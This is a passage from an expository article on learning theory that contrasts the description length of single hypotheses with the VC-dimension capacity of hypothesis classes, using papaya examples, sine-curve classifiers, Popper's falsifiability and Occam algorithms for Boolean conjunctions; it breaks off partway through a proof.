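# Simplicity of single hypotheses and capacity of hypothesis classes in learning theory

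## Why capacity belongs to a class and not to a single hypothesis

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of inference from examples. Its central problem is to determine when a rule that fits the collected examples will also hold for new ones. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations in the 1960s, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant added a model of learning by computer in 1984. Machine learning textbooks often link the theory's results to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well.

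"Simple" has two meanings in this literature. A single rule is simple if it has a short description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down in some formal language. The word can also describe a whole class of rules with low capacity, meaning that the rules can fit few different patterns between them. The best-known measure of capacity is VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The main guarantees of reliable learning are theorems about capacity. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) points out that some well-known arguments for Occam's razor rely on the link between small classes and reliable learning but use "simple" for individual rules. Whether that step is legitimate depends on what the theorems prove.

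### The learning problem

The most basic setting is binary classification. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, introduces it with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Each papaya is an instance, represented by one number for colour and one for softness, and its label is 1 (tasty) or 0 (not tasty). A hypothesis is a single rule that assigns a label to every possible instance, including papayas the newcomer will never see. The m papayas the newcomer tastes, together with their labels, form the training sample.

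Everything below rests on the assumption that every papaya, whether in the sample or encountered later, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution over papayas and their tastes. The newcomer does not know this distribution, and the guarantees hold whatever it is.

The empirical error of a hypothesis h, written E(h), is the share of the training sample that h labels wrongly. Its true risk, R(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new instance from the same distribution as the sample. The learner wants to know R(h) but can compute only E(h).

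Empirical risk minimization, which picks a hypothesis with the lowest empirical error, can fail badly if the choice of hypotheses is unrestricted. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a hypothesis that gives every papaya in the sample its observed label and calls all other papayas bad. Its empirical error is zero whatever the sample. If half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its true risk is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. The usual remedy is to restrict the choice to a hypothesis class H, a set of hypotheses fixed before seeing the data.

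### A hypothesis fixed before the data arrive

Take a single hypothesis h that someone wrote down before tasting anything. Each example is then like one throw of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(h), and E(h) is the share of throws that landed on "wrong". By the law of large numbers E(h) approaches R(h) as the sample grows, but that law gives no figure for a sample of any particular size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, supplies one:

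P( |E(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between E(h) and R(h) is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) this comes to about 0.043. Four times as many examples would halve it.

The formula depends on the sample size and the confidence level, but not on h. The rule "all papayas are tasty" takes four words to state and has a gap of at most 0.043. The same bound holds for a rule that divides the range of colours and softnesses into a million cells and looks up a separate label for each cell in a printed table at least a few hundred pages long. The only condition is that someone printed the table before the tasting began.

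### When the data choose the hypothesis

The coin argument fails when we use the data to choose the hypothesis, as we do in learning. Suppose that taste is pure chance, so that every papaya is tasty with probability 1/2 whatever its colour and softness. Every hypothesis then has a true risk of exactly 1/2. Let H contain 2^20 (1,048,576) hypotheses, each a table of labels produced beforehand by tossing coins, and let the newcomer taste 20 different papayas. The chance that any given hypothesis labels all 20 correctly is 1 in 1,048,576, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. In that case, empirical risk minimization will return a hypothesis with empirical error 0 and true risk 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each hypothesis taken by itself, but it does not apply to a hypothesis chosen using the sample.

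For a finite class the repair is simple. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. For each h in H, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a sample on which E(h) and R(h) differ by more than ε. Add these probabilities up over the whole class:

P( some h in H has |E(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 |H| exp(−2mε²)

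Here |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ again gives a gap that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every member of H at once:

√( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

Choosing freely from a class H adds the term ln|H| to the bound. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap rises from 0.043 for a single hypothesis fixed in advance to about 0.094 for a class of 2^20 hypotheses. Bringing it back to 0.043 would take about 4,760 examples. Because the term is logarithmic, the gap grows slowly with the size of the class. A class of 2^40 hypotheses, about a million times as large, has a gap of about 0.125 with the original 1,000 examples.

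Uniform convergence is the guarantee that, with high probability, the empirical error E is close to the true risk R for all hypotheses in a class H at once. It justifies empirical risk minimization. Suppose E and R differ by at most ε for every hypothesis in H, and let h be the hypothesis with the lowest empirical error and g the one with the lowest true risk. Then R(h) ≤ E(h) + ε by uniform convergence, E(h) ≤ E(g) because h has the lowest empirical error, and E(g) ≤ R(g) + ε by uniform convergence again. So R(h) ≤ R(g) + 2ε, which means the true risk of the hypothesis chosen by empirical risk minimization is within 2ε of the lowest in H.

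The bound is tighter under realizability, the assumption that the class contains a hypothesis with no error. A hypothesis with true risk above ε labels m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). By the union bound, any hypothesis that fits the whole sample then has true risk below (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, or about 0.017 for 2^20 hypotheses and 1,000 examples. This bound again depends on the number of hypotheses and not on their form. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the same result and short proof.

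These bounds alone do not guarantee a good hypothesis. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, an introduction to the field, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) stress that a hypothesis can generalize well, in the sense that its empirical error is a good estimate of its true risk, and still be bad. For example, a rule that is wrong about half the sample and half of all new instances generalizes perfectly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split the gap between a learned hypothesis and the best possible one into two parts. The estimation error is how much worse the learned hypothesis is than the best one in the class, and the approximation error is how much worse the best one in the class is than the best one of all. A smaller class makes the estimation error easier to control, but it may leave out every good hypothesis.

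Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the sequel to the 2024 paper of the same main title, cautions that the 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Once the method has returned a particular hypothesis with low empirical error, it does not follow that this hypothesis has low true risk with probability 95%. That conclusion takes a further step of reasoning, of a kind that statisticians have long argued about. Sterkenburg still accepts the guarantees as a justification of the method, as does most of the field.

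### Counting labellings instead of hypotheses

For an infinite class, ln|H| is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Even ordinary classes can be infinite. For example, if each hypothesis calls a papaya tasty when its hardness is below some number a, the class contains one hypothesis for every real number a. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a practical workaround. A computer that stores a in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 thresholds, and for that many hypotheses the finite-class formula gives a gap of about 0.155 with 1,000 examples. But the result then depends on how the computer stores numbers.

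Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced a better way of counting in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They had the results in draft in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. They started from Bernoulli's theorem, an early law of large numbers, which concerns the frequency of one event. Many applications require estimating the probabilities of a whole class of events from the same sample, and they noted that convergence across a class can fail even in very simple cases. In a learning problem, each hypothesis has a corresponding event, which is that the hypothesis mislabels an example.

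On a finite sample, most hypotheses in an infinite class give the same labels as some other hypothesis in the class. As a hardness threshold moves across 100 papayas of different hardness, the labelling changes only when the threshold passes a papaya. The thresholds therefore produce only 101 of the 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible labellings.

Counting labellings of the sample does not quite suffice, because true risk also depends on instances outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining another sample of the same size. If some hypothesis has an empirical error far from its true risk, then with probability at least 1/2 its error rates on the two samples also lie noticeably apart. That comparison involves only 2m points. The class produces a finite number of labellings on them, so the union bound can run over labellings in place of hypotheses. Write G(m) for the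 growth function, the largest number of labellings that the class produces on any m points. The result, for samples of at least 2/ε² examples, is

P( some h in H has |E(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 G(2m) exp(−ε²m/8)

For thresholds, G(2m) is 2m + 1. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap comes to about 0.31, which is worse than in the 64-bit calculation because the 1971 constants are loose. With 100,000 examples it is about 0.036. If G grows like a power of m, the exponential factor shrinks faster than G grows, so the gap approaches zero. If G doubles with every additional point, the bound never becomes useful.

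VC dimension distinguishes these cases. A class shatters a set of k points if its hypotheses produce all 2^k possible labellings of them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point, since the threshold a can lie on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because a threshold that labels the softer of two papayas 0 must also label the harder one 0, so the labelling (0, 1) never occurs. Intervals, the hypotheses that assign label 1 between two numbers a and b and label 0 elsewhere, have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one of them, or neither. But no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one, so the labelling (1, 0, 1) never occurs.

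One missing labelling on small sets has large consequences on big ones. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a growth function either equals 2^m for every m or stays below a fixed power of m plus one, with nothing in between. The sharper form goes by the name of Sauer's lemma, although Shelah and Perles also proved it independently. If a class has VC dimension d, then

G(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

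where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. Once m exceeds d + 1, the sum is at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m (e is the base of natural logarithms). For thresholds and 100 points the lemma gives 1 + 100 = 101, exactly the number from the sliding threshold. For intervals it gives 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051, which is again exact.

### The fundamental theorem

These pieces combine into what the field calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. Say that a class is learnable if some learning method can, for any ε and δ, return a hypothesis whose true risk is within ε of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a sample whose size does not depend on the distribution. For binary classification the following statements are equivalent:

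- The class has finite VC dimension.
- The class has the uniform convergence property.
- The class is learnable.
- Empirical risk minimization learns the class.

Sauer's lemma and the 1971 bound show that finite dimension implies uniform convergence, and the three-step argument above leads from there to empirical risk minimization. The converse, that learnability implies finite dimension, needs a different argument. Suppose that a class shatters some set of 2m points, and that the distribution picks each of these points with equal probability. A sample of m examples reveals the labels of at most half of them. The class contains a hypothesis for every labelling of the remaining points, so the sample gives no information about their labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive from this that for every learning method there is a distribution on which some hypothesis in the class makes no errors,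 but the method returns, with probability at least 1/7, a hypothesis with true risk of at least 1/8. Srebro's lecture slides, *Computational and Statistical Learning Theory*, use the same argument to show that reliable learning takes at least about half as many examples as the VC dimension, so no finite sample is enough for a class of infinite dimension.

The quantitative version fixes the price up to constant factors. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed both for uniform convergence and for learning lies between two constant multiples of

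(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Under realizability, ε replaces ε², and the upper limit has d ln(1/ε) in place of d. Halving the dimension therefore roughly halves the data needed when d is large. Low capacity is good for learning in this sense, and the benefit is strong because the lower limit applies to every learning method. The theorem covers only binary classification with the error measure used here, and some other problems can be learned without uniform convergence. Its bounds are also for the worst distribution, and Sterkenburg (2024) notes that they can be far too pessimistic for the distributions people meet in practice.

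### A class with one member

A class that contains a single hypothesis has VC dimension 0. To shatter even one point, a class needs one hypothesis that labels the point 0 and another that labels it 1. A class with one member therefore shatters only the empty set, which every class shatters, as Blumer and colleagues remark.

A class with only one member has VC dimension 0, whatever that member is. This holds both for the class containing only "all papayas are tasty" and for the class containing only the table with a million entries, so VC dimension cannot rank single hypotheses. Adding a hypothesis or two does not help much. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d hypotheses, so a finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|. Any two different hypotheses disagree on at least one point and so shatter it. Every class of two or three hypotheses therefore has VC dimension 1, however short or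 long its members are.

A hypothesis also can't be assigned the capacity of the class that contains it, because many classes contain it. The rule "tasty if hardness is below 3" belongs to the class containing only itself, which has dimension 0, to the class of thresholds, which has dimension 1, and to the class of all possible hypotheses, which has infinite dimension. How far a good fit to the sample can mislead depends on the set of alternatives from which the method could have chosen, and this set differs between the three classes even though the rule is the same. When a hypothesis is fixed in advance, the class has one member, so ln|H| = 0 and the finite-class formula reduces to the Hoeffding bound for a single hypothesis, which gives a gap of 0.043 at 1,000 examples.

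This does not weaken the case for low capacity. Blumer and colleagues call one-member classes trivial and exclude them from their main theorem, reasonably, since there is nothing to learn when only one answer is available. Such a class can have an excellent guarantee on the gap even if its hypothesis is wrong half the time. But the exclusion also means that the theorem gives no basis for preferring one such class, and therefore its single hypothesis, over another.

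### Description length

Ranking single hypotheses requires a measure other than capacity, such as description length. A description language is a code that assigns bit strings to hypotheses. A hypothesis may have several expressions in the language, just as many different programs compute the same function, and its description length is the number of bits in the shortest one. Sterkenburg recounts that the computer scientist Judea Pearl used a definition of this type in 1978, taking the complexity of a hypothesis to be that of the simplest sentence that represents it. Description length requires a language but, unlike VC dimension, no class of alternatives.

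The two measures can differ greatly even in standard examples. In the threshold example, if a is one of 2^20 evenly spaced values, a fixed-length code needs 20 bits to name a threshold. A finer grid would need more bits, but the VC dimension would stay at 1. The gap is larger in an example from Blumer and colleagues, where each rule assigns weights to n yes-or-no features, adds up the weights of the features present and compares the total with a cutoff. For 100 features there are at least 2^4950 different rules of this form. Fewer than 2^4950 bit strings are shorter than 4,950 bits, so in any description language some of these rules have a description length of at least 4,950 bits. The VC dimension of the class is at most 101. A learning method that returns a rule with a very long description therefore has the same guarantee, and needs the same amount of data, as one that returns a short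 rule from the same class.

The two measures are nevertheless connected. Only 2^(n+1) − 1 bit strings have n bits or fewer, so the hypotheses with short descriptions form a small class, and the finite-class bound applies to them. Blumer and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines under the name of Occam's razor, and Srebro derives a related guarantee by giving shorter hypotheses more weight before seeing the data. In the finite-class bound, however, length matters only because it limits the number of hypotheses. It is therefore unclear what else shortness contributes, and any attempt to justify Occam's razor in this way has to address that question.

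## Sine curves: one parameter and infinite VC dimension

Scientists who compare curves often count adjustable parameters, the numbers that one must fix to pick a single curve out of a family. A straight line y = ax + b has two and a parabola has three. Sterkenburg traces this definition of simplicity back at least to the statistician Harold Jeffreys in 1939. A class with one parameter can still have infinite VC dimension, and Burges (1998) presents an example by E. Levin and J. S. Denker in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*. It is a counterexample to the idea that the number of parameters connects description length with capacity. That idea is appealing because a curve with few parameters seems quick to write down and a family with few parameters seems to leave little room for fitting data.

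### One number that stores all the labels

Let each instance be a single positive number x. For every real number α, the class contains the hypothesis

h_α(x) = 1 if sin(αx) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The hypothesis assigns label 1 wherever the wave lies above the axis. A larger α increases the wave's frequency, so the labels alternate more often.

To prove that the VC dimension is infinite, one has to find, for every m, some set of m points that the class shatters. The points 10^-1, 10^-2, …, 10^-m will do. Let someone choose any labels y_1, …, y_m for them, each 0 or 1, and set

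α = π(1 + (1 − y_1)·10 + (1 − y_2)·10² + … + (1 − y_m)·10^m)

The two points 0.1 and 0.01 have four labellings to check. The sine is positive between 0 and π, negative between π and 2π, and repeats every 2π.

| Labels of 0.1 and 0.01 | α | αx at 0.1 | αx at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | π | 0.1π (positive) | 0.01π (positive) |
| 0, 1 | 11π | 1.1π (negative) | 0.11π (positive) |
| 1, 0 | 101π | 10.1π, same as 0.1π (positive) | 1.01π (negative) |
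| 0, 0 | 111π | 11.1π, same as 1.1π (negative) | 1.11π (negative) |

The general proof follows the same pattern. We multiply α by the point 10^-j and divide by π. The terms for later points (i > j) become multiples of 10, which shift the sine by whole periods. The term for the point itself becomes 1 − y_j. The terms for earlier points, together with the leading 1, add up to a remainder r that is at least 10^-j and less than 1/9. The sine at this point is therefore sin(π(1 − y_j + r)). If y_j = 1, this is sin(πr), which is positive. If y_j = 0, it is sin(π + πr), which is negative. Every point therefore gets the label chosen for it, and since m was arbitrary, the VC dimension is infinite. By the fundamental theorem, no learning method can learn this class.

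The class has infinite VC dimension, but it does not shatter every finite set of points. Burges gives the example of four equally spaced points, x, 2x, 3x and 4x, which the class cannot label 1, 1, 0, 1. Write δ for αx after subtracting whole periods. Label 1 at x requires δ to lie between 0 and π, and label 1 at 2x then requires δ to be below π/2. Label 0 at 3x requires δ to be at least π/3. Then 4δ lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the label at 4x must be 0. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) therefore incorrectly states that the class shatters any finite set of distinct points on the axis.

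The exception hardly matters for random samples. Romeijn, in *Inherent Complexity* (2017), argues that points drawn at random from an interval have, with probability one, no regular spacing of this kind, and that infinitely many sine curves then come arbitrarily close to all of them. A newcomer with the sine class could therefore fit practically any sample perfectly, even if taste were random.

### How long the parameter has to be

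The formula for α writes the labels into the decimal digits of α/π in reverse order, with 0 and 1 exchanged, and adds a final 1. For ten points, α can be as large as 11,111,111,111π, or about 35 billion, and an error of only π in α can change a label. Each additional point adds a digit to α/π.

A cleverer formula would not avoid this, because the 2^m labellings of m points require 2^m different values of α, and only 2^m − 1 bit strings are shorter than m bits. In any code for α, some labelling therefore needs a value that takes at least m bits to write down, which is the length of a list of the labels. For 1,000 papayas, at least one of the sine rules takes 1,000 bits or more to describe, although it has only one parameter. Other rules in the class have short descriptions, such as the one with α = π. Parameter count, the description length of one curve and the capacity of the class are thus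 three different quantities. For the sine curves, the parameter count is 1, the description length varies from curve to curve without limit, and the capacity is infinite.

Allowing a parameter many digits is not enough to give a class high capacity. Hardness thresholds can also have any number of digits, yet their VC dimension is 1. Changing a late digit of a threshold moves the boundary only slightly, so few or no papayas change label, but when the sine wave has a high frequency, changing a late digit of α can change labels anywhere along the axis.

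The sine class has infinite VC dimension only if its parameter α has unlimited precision, and Corfield and colleagues mention limiting that precision as a possible way to reduce the class's capacity. If a computer stores α in 64 bits, the VC dimension is at most 64, and the finite-class bound is the same as for thresholds stored in 64 bits.

### Polynomials, where the measures agree

Parameter counting is appealing largely because it works for polynomials. Suppose each hypothesis assigns label 1 wherever a polynomial p of degree at most n is positive. The polynomial has n + 1 coefficients, and one can choose them to give it any values at n + 1 different points. Positive values at the points with label 1 and negative values at the others produce any labelling, so the class shatters these points. It cannot shatter n + 2 points, because alternating labels would require p to reach zero at least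 n + 1 times, and a polynomial of degree n does so at most n times. The VC dimension is therefore n + 1, the number of coefficients. Burges proves that flat boundaries also have VC dimension n + 1 when instances have n features. For example, straight lines that divide papayas by colour and softness have three coefficients and form a class of VC dimension 3.

In his lecture course *Learning From Data*, Abu-Mostafa uses a 17th-order polynomial to illustrate how a hypothesis and its class can both be complex. The polynomial is complex in itself and is also one of many. Someone who works mainly with polynomials would have little reason to separate the two kinds of complexity.

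Even here, the number of parameters depends on how one describes the class. Multiplying all the coefficients of p by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so one could also say that the class has n adjustable parameters. Writing the threshold rule as "tasty if hardness is below a + b + c" gives it three parameters, but the class contains the same hypotheses and still has VC dimension 1.

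### Whether low capacity deserves the name of simplicity

Theorists agree on the mathematics of the sine class but disagree about what it implies for Occam's razor. As Sterkenburg reports, Vapnik took the razor in a 1998 book to recommend the explanation with the fewest free parameters. Since no theoretical result supports that recommendation, he called the principle "misleading" and suggested that statistical inference should perhaps discard it. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos also used the sine class to argue that a theorem supporting low VC dimension does not support simplicity, because a family naturally written with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension.

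Both arguments assume that the number of parameters measures simplicity, and the sine class gives as much reason to doubt that assumption as to doubt the razor. Romeijn shows how parameter counting can fail using a scatter plot of car accidents against distance driven. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two standard formulas for comparing statistical models, score a model by its best fit minus a penalty that grows with the number of parameters. A straight line through the origin has one parameter and a parabola through the origin has two. A cosine wave with adjustable height and frequency also has two, and it passes almost exactly through every point. The wave therefore scores better than the parabola and most likely better than the line. But moving a single point slightly changes the best-fitting wave completely, and nearly all the waves that fit the existing points will miss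 the next one. Romeijn concludes that the wave model has an "inherent complexity" that its parameter count does not reflect.

He also estimates how few of the waves fit. If the plot has height H and the curve may miss each point by at most ε, a share of about 4ε/(πH) of the frequencies fits one point, and that share raised to the power m fits m points. With a tolerance of 1% of the height and ten points, about one frequency in 10^19 fits. Specifying such a frequency takes some 19 digits, about two per point, so here too the model uses fewer parameters but needs more digits. Romeijn proposes judging a model by the average fit of all its curves, weighted by a prior probability, instead of by its best fit. The wave model then scores poorly because so few of its curves fit.

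In *Inductive Simplicity and the Matrix* (2003), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni list five conceptions of a simpler theory, including a short description, membership of a class with few parameters and membership of a class with low VC dimension. They reject the parameter count because the curves a·sin(bx) + c have only three parameters but can fit almost any data, and it would be irrational always to prefer them to polynomials with four parameters. They propose that VC dimension might measure the relevant kind of simplicity. But on Sterkenburg's reading, they are reluctant to connect VC dimension with simplicity in their later book, *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), where it appears as an alternative to simplicity.

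In the 2003 paper, Harman and Kulkarni also try to extend the simplicity of classes to single hypotheses. They compare an ordinary scientific hypothesis with the sceptical hypothesis that a demon makes everything appear as if the ordinary one were true. Both predict the same data, but Harman and Kulkarni suggest that the ordinary hypothesis is simpler because its phrasing places it in a smaller class. The demon hypothesis belongs to the class "the data will be as if φ were true", where φ can be any scientific hypothesis, and this class has infinite VC dimension.

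This argument depends on which class the demon hypothesis is assigned to, and VC dimension does not determine that choice. Suppose that φ ranges only over the small class containing the ordinary hypothesis. Each demon hypothesis then makes the same predictions as its ordinary counterpart, so the two classes have the same VC dimension. Anyone who prefers the ordinary hypothesis needs some other reason for assigning the demon hypothesis to the larger class.

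Sterkenburg treats capacity as one notion of simplicity, which applies only to classes of hypotheses. On this view, the sine class is extremely complex because it can fit so many patterns, and its single parameter reflects only how the class is written. Much of the disagreement is about words, since Vapnik, Romeijn and Sterkenburg all deny that having few parameters makes a class safe to learn from. Vapnik's conclusion holds against a version of Occam's razor based on counting parameters, but it does not rule out one based on choosing classes of low capacity. No one in this dispute uses capacity to argue for preferring one sine curve to another.

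### What survives a change of description

Sterkenburg trusts capacity mainly because it is robust. The VC dimension of a class depends only on which labellings its hypotheses produce, so renaming the hypotheses doesn't change it. Writing α as the sum of two parameters β and γ gives the sine class two parameters but leaves its hypotheses and its infinite VC dimension unchanged. Redescribing a class can also reduce the number of parameters. Romeijn points out that two numbers can be combined into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.135… and 0.246… become 0.123456…, and both can be recovered from the result. Every family with two real parameters therefore has a contrived description with one. The philosopher Graham Priest raised problems of this kind for simplicity in 1976, and Sterkenburg cites Thomas Bonk's 2023 critique of parameter counting. Description length has a similar weakness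 because it depends on the description language.

VC dimension also stays the same under a one-to-one renaming of the instances. If the newcomer records the logarithm of each papaya's hardness instead of the hardness, and translates every hypothesis to match, each set that the class shattered before corresponds to a set that it shatters now. A straight boundary may become curved, so measures of how wiggly a single hypothesis looks can change. This invariance applies to a particular class, not to a recipe such as "use straight lines", because a newcomer who switches to logarithms and then chooses all straight lines on the new scale has chosen a different class.

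In the sequel to his 2024 paper, Sterkenburg discusses a redescription, found by the philosopher Daniel Steel, that does change the VC dimension. Steel noted that VC dimension depends on what counts as one unit of data, and imagined merging every two observations into one. A class with VC dimension 100 can produce every labelling of some set of 100 papayas. If each unit is instead a pair of papayas, the class can produce every outcome on at most 50 pairs, so its VC dimension falls to 50 although no hypothesis has changed.

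Sterkenburg replies that the merger also changes the learning problem. A sample of 1,000 papayas becomes a sample of 500 pairs, so the ratio of dimension to sample size is 1/10 both before and after. When the dimension is large, the learning guarantees depend on that ratio, and regrouping cannot make learning easier. The reply works because capacity is used in a theorem about sample sizes, and dimension and sample size are counted in the same unit. It also means that comparing the VC dimensions of two classes requires agreeing on that unit first.

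Romeijn adds a reservation about the broader idea of inherent complexity. If we call a model of numerical curves versatile because it fits a wide variety of patterns, we need some measure of how similar two patterns are, and that measure may reflect how people happen to conceptualize the data. This problem mostly doesn't arise in binary classification, because a sample of m instances has exactly 2^m possible labellings, and we can count those that a class produces without judging how similar they are.

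### Popper's falsifiability and VC dimension

Long before Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Karl Popper connected simplicity with the range of data a theory can accommodate. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), he argued that science advances through theories that observations could refute, and he equated a theory's simplicity with its degree of falsifiability. He measured this degree by the theory's dimension, which he defined as the largest number d such that no d observations can refute the theory.

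Corfield and colleagues show that Popper's dimension differs from VC dimension, although the definitions are similar. In classification terms, Popper's dimension is the largest d for which a class shatters every set of d points, while VC dimension requires only that it shatter some set of d points. Straight lines in the plane shatter every pair of points and many triples, but they cannot give three collinear points the labels 1, 0, 1 in order. Their Popper dimension is therefore 2 and their VC dimension 3. For flat boundaries in n-dimensional space, the Popper dimension remains 2 while the VC dimension rises to n + 1.

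Popper also believed that the number of free parameters indicates how falsifiable a family of curves is. He assigned a dimension of five to the theory that all planets move in ellipses. Corfield and colleagues object that three observed positions in a straight line would refute it, so by his own definition its dimension is two. They add that he described sine curves as simple without considering how many points it takes to refute them. But his definition supports him better on the sine classifiers than they allow, because Burges's four equally spaced points can refute the whole class. Its Popper dimension is therefore at most 3, even though its VC dimension is infinite.

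The appropriate dimension depends on how the observations are obtained. Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper was interested in active inquiry, in which a scientist looks for the observation most likely to refute a theory. Take the theory that a flat boundary separates women from men by weight, height and waist size. Given a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, the scientist can search for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The man would then lie on a straight line between the two women, so no flat boundary could separate him from both. A learner who receives random examples cannot arrange such a case, and exact alignments almost never occur by chance when measurements vary continuously. *Falsifiability* in Popper's sense can therefore be high for a class that will fit nearly any random sample. In *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension*,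 Seldin and Schölkopf (2013) find closer counterparts to his concept in the theory of learning by queries, where the learner chooses an instance and asks for its label.

The two measures can move in opposite directions when a theory applies to more objects. For Popper, a claim about all heavenly bodies is more falsifiable than the same claim about planets, because more observations could refute it. Adding instances to the domain of a hypothesis class can raise its VC dimension but never lower it, because the class still shatters every set it shattered before.

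Balduzzi (2011), in *Falsification and future performance*, argues that a different measure of capacity fits Popper's idea more directly. Empirical VC entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings that a class produces on the sample actually drawn. The sample size minus this entropy measures, in bits, how much the class rules out. Thresholds produce 101 labellings of 100 papayas, which gives an entropy of about 6.7 bits, so they rule out about 93 of the 100 bits. The sine class produces every labelling of the points 10^-1 to 10^-100 and rules out nothing. Balduzzi restates a standard bound on true risk to show that, for a given fit and sample size, the bound is tighter the more labellings the class excludes.

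## Boolean conjunctions and the theorem named after Occam's razor

The descriptions of sine rules have no upper limit on their length. If a learning method returns only rules with short descriptions, it chooses from a small class, because few bit strings are short. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth used this fact to prove a theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that if an efficient procedure finds, for any sample, a hypothesis that fits the sample and is nearly as short as possible, then the procedure yields an efficient learning method in Valiant's sense. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

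### Learning a conjunction

Suppose the newcomer records 20 yes-or-no features of each papaya, such as whether it is yellow, soft, fragrant or bruised. These features have 2^20 (1,048,576) possible combinations. Suppose the true rule is a conjunction, meaning that a papaya is tasty exactly when it meets every condition on a list, such as "yellow and not bruised". Each condition, or literal, is a feature or its negation. A conjunction can include a feature, include its negation or leave the feature out, so there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) conjunctions. This count omits contradictory lists such as "yellow and not yellow", which all give the same rule, that no papaya is tasty.

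Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, use a simple learning method for this task. It starts with all 40 literals and ignores the papayas that taste bad. For each tasty papaya, it deletes the literals that are false of it. For example, with only the four features named above, if the first tasty papaya is yellow, soft, fragrant and unbruised, the remaining literals are "yellow", "soft", "fragrant" and "not bruised". If the next tasty one is yellow, hard, fragrant and unbruised, the method deletes "soft".

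The resulting conjunction always fits the sample. Every tasty papaya in the sample meets all the remaining conditions, because the method deleted any condition that a tasty papaya failed. The conditions of the true rule all remain, since every tasty papaya meets them. A papaya that tastes bad fails at least one condition of the true rule, so it does not satisfy the conjunction.

Once the sample includes a tasty papaya, this method returns the longest conjunction that fits. In the example, that conjunction includes "fragrant", which the true rule does not mention. Kearns and Vazirani nevertheless count the method as an Occam algorithm, because even the longest conjunction over 20 features is short compared with a large sample.

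### Occam algorithms as compression

Write c for the true rule, size(c) for its description length in bits, n for the number of features and m for the number of examples. In Kearns and Vazirani's definition, a learning method is an Occam algorithm if there are constants β ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1 such that, for every sample with labels from c, it returns a hypothesis h that fits the whole sample and satisfies

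size(h) ≤ (n·size(c))^β · m^α

The first factor makes the limit rise with size(c), which is necessary because the shortest hypothesis that fits may be c itself. The second factor lets the hypothesis grow with the sample, but more slowly. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, explain that the definition does not require the shortest hypothesis because finding it is NP-hard for many classes, which means that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case.

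An Occam algorithm compresses the labels of the sample. Listing the labels of m papayas takes m bits. Anyone who has the unlabelled papayas and the hypothesis h can recover all the labels by applying h, and h takes far fewer than m bits if m is large enough. For 250 papayas, the list takes 250 bits, while a fixed-length code needs only 32 bits for any conjunction over 20 features.

Storing the sample in a table does not qualify. A table with an arbitrary answer for all other papayas also fits every sample, but it uses n + 1 bits per example, 20 for the features and one for the label. For 250 papayas, that is 5,250 bits. Because the table's length grows in proportion to m, it would require α = 1, which the definition excludes.

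The definition concerns only the sample and assumes nothing about where the instances came from. The theorem shows that if the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, an Occam algorithm will predict well.

### The proof

The cardinality version, which counts hypotheses, comes first. Let H_m be the set of hypotheses the method could return for some sample of m examples, given n and the size of the true rule. This set does not depend on which sample the newcomer draws. A hypothesis is bad if its true risk is above ε.

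The rest is the earlier argument for a finite class under realizability. A bad hypothesis survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so by the union bound the probability that any in H_m survives is at most |H_m|(1 − ε)^m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned hypothesis therefore has a true risk of at most ε if

m ≥ (ln|H_m| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

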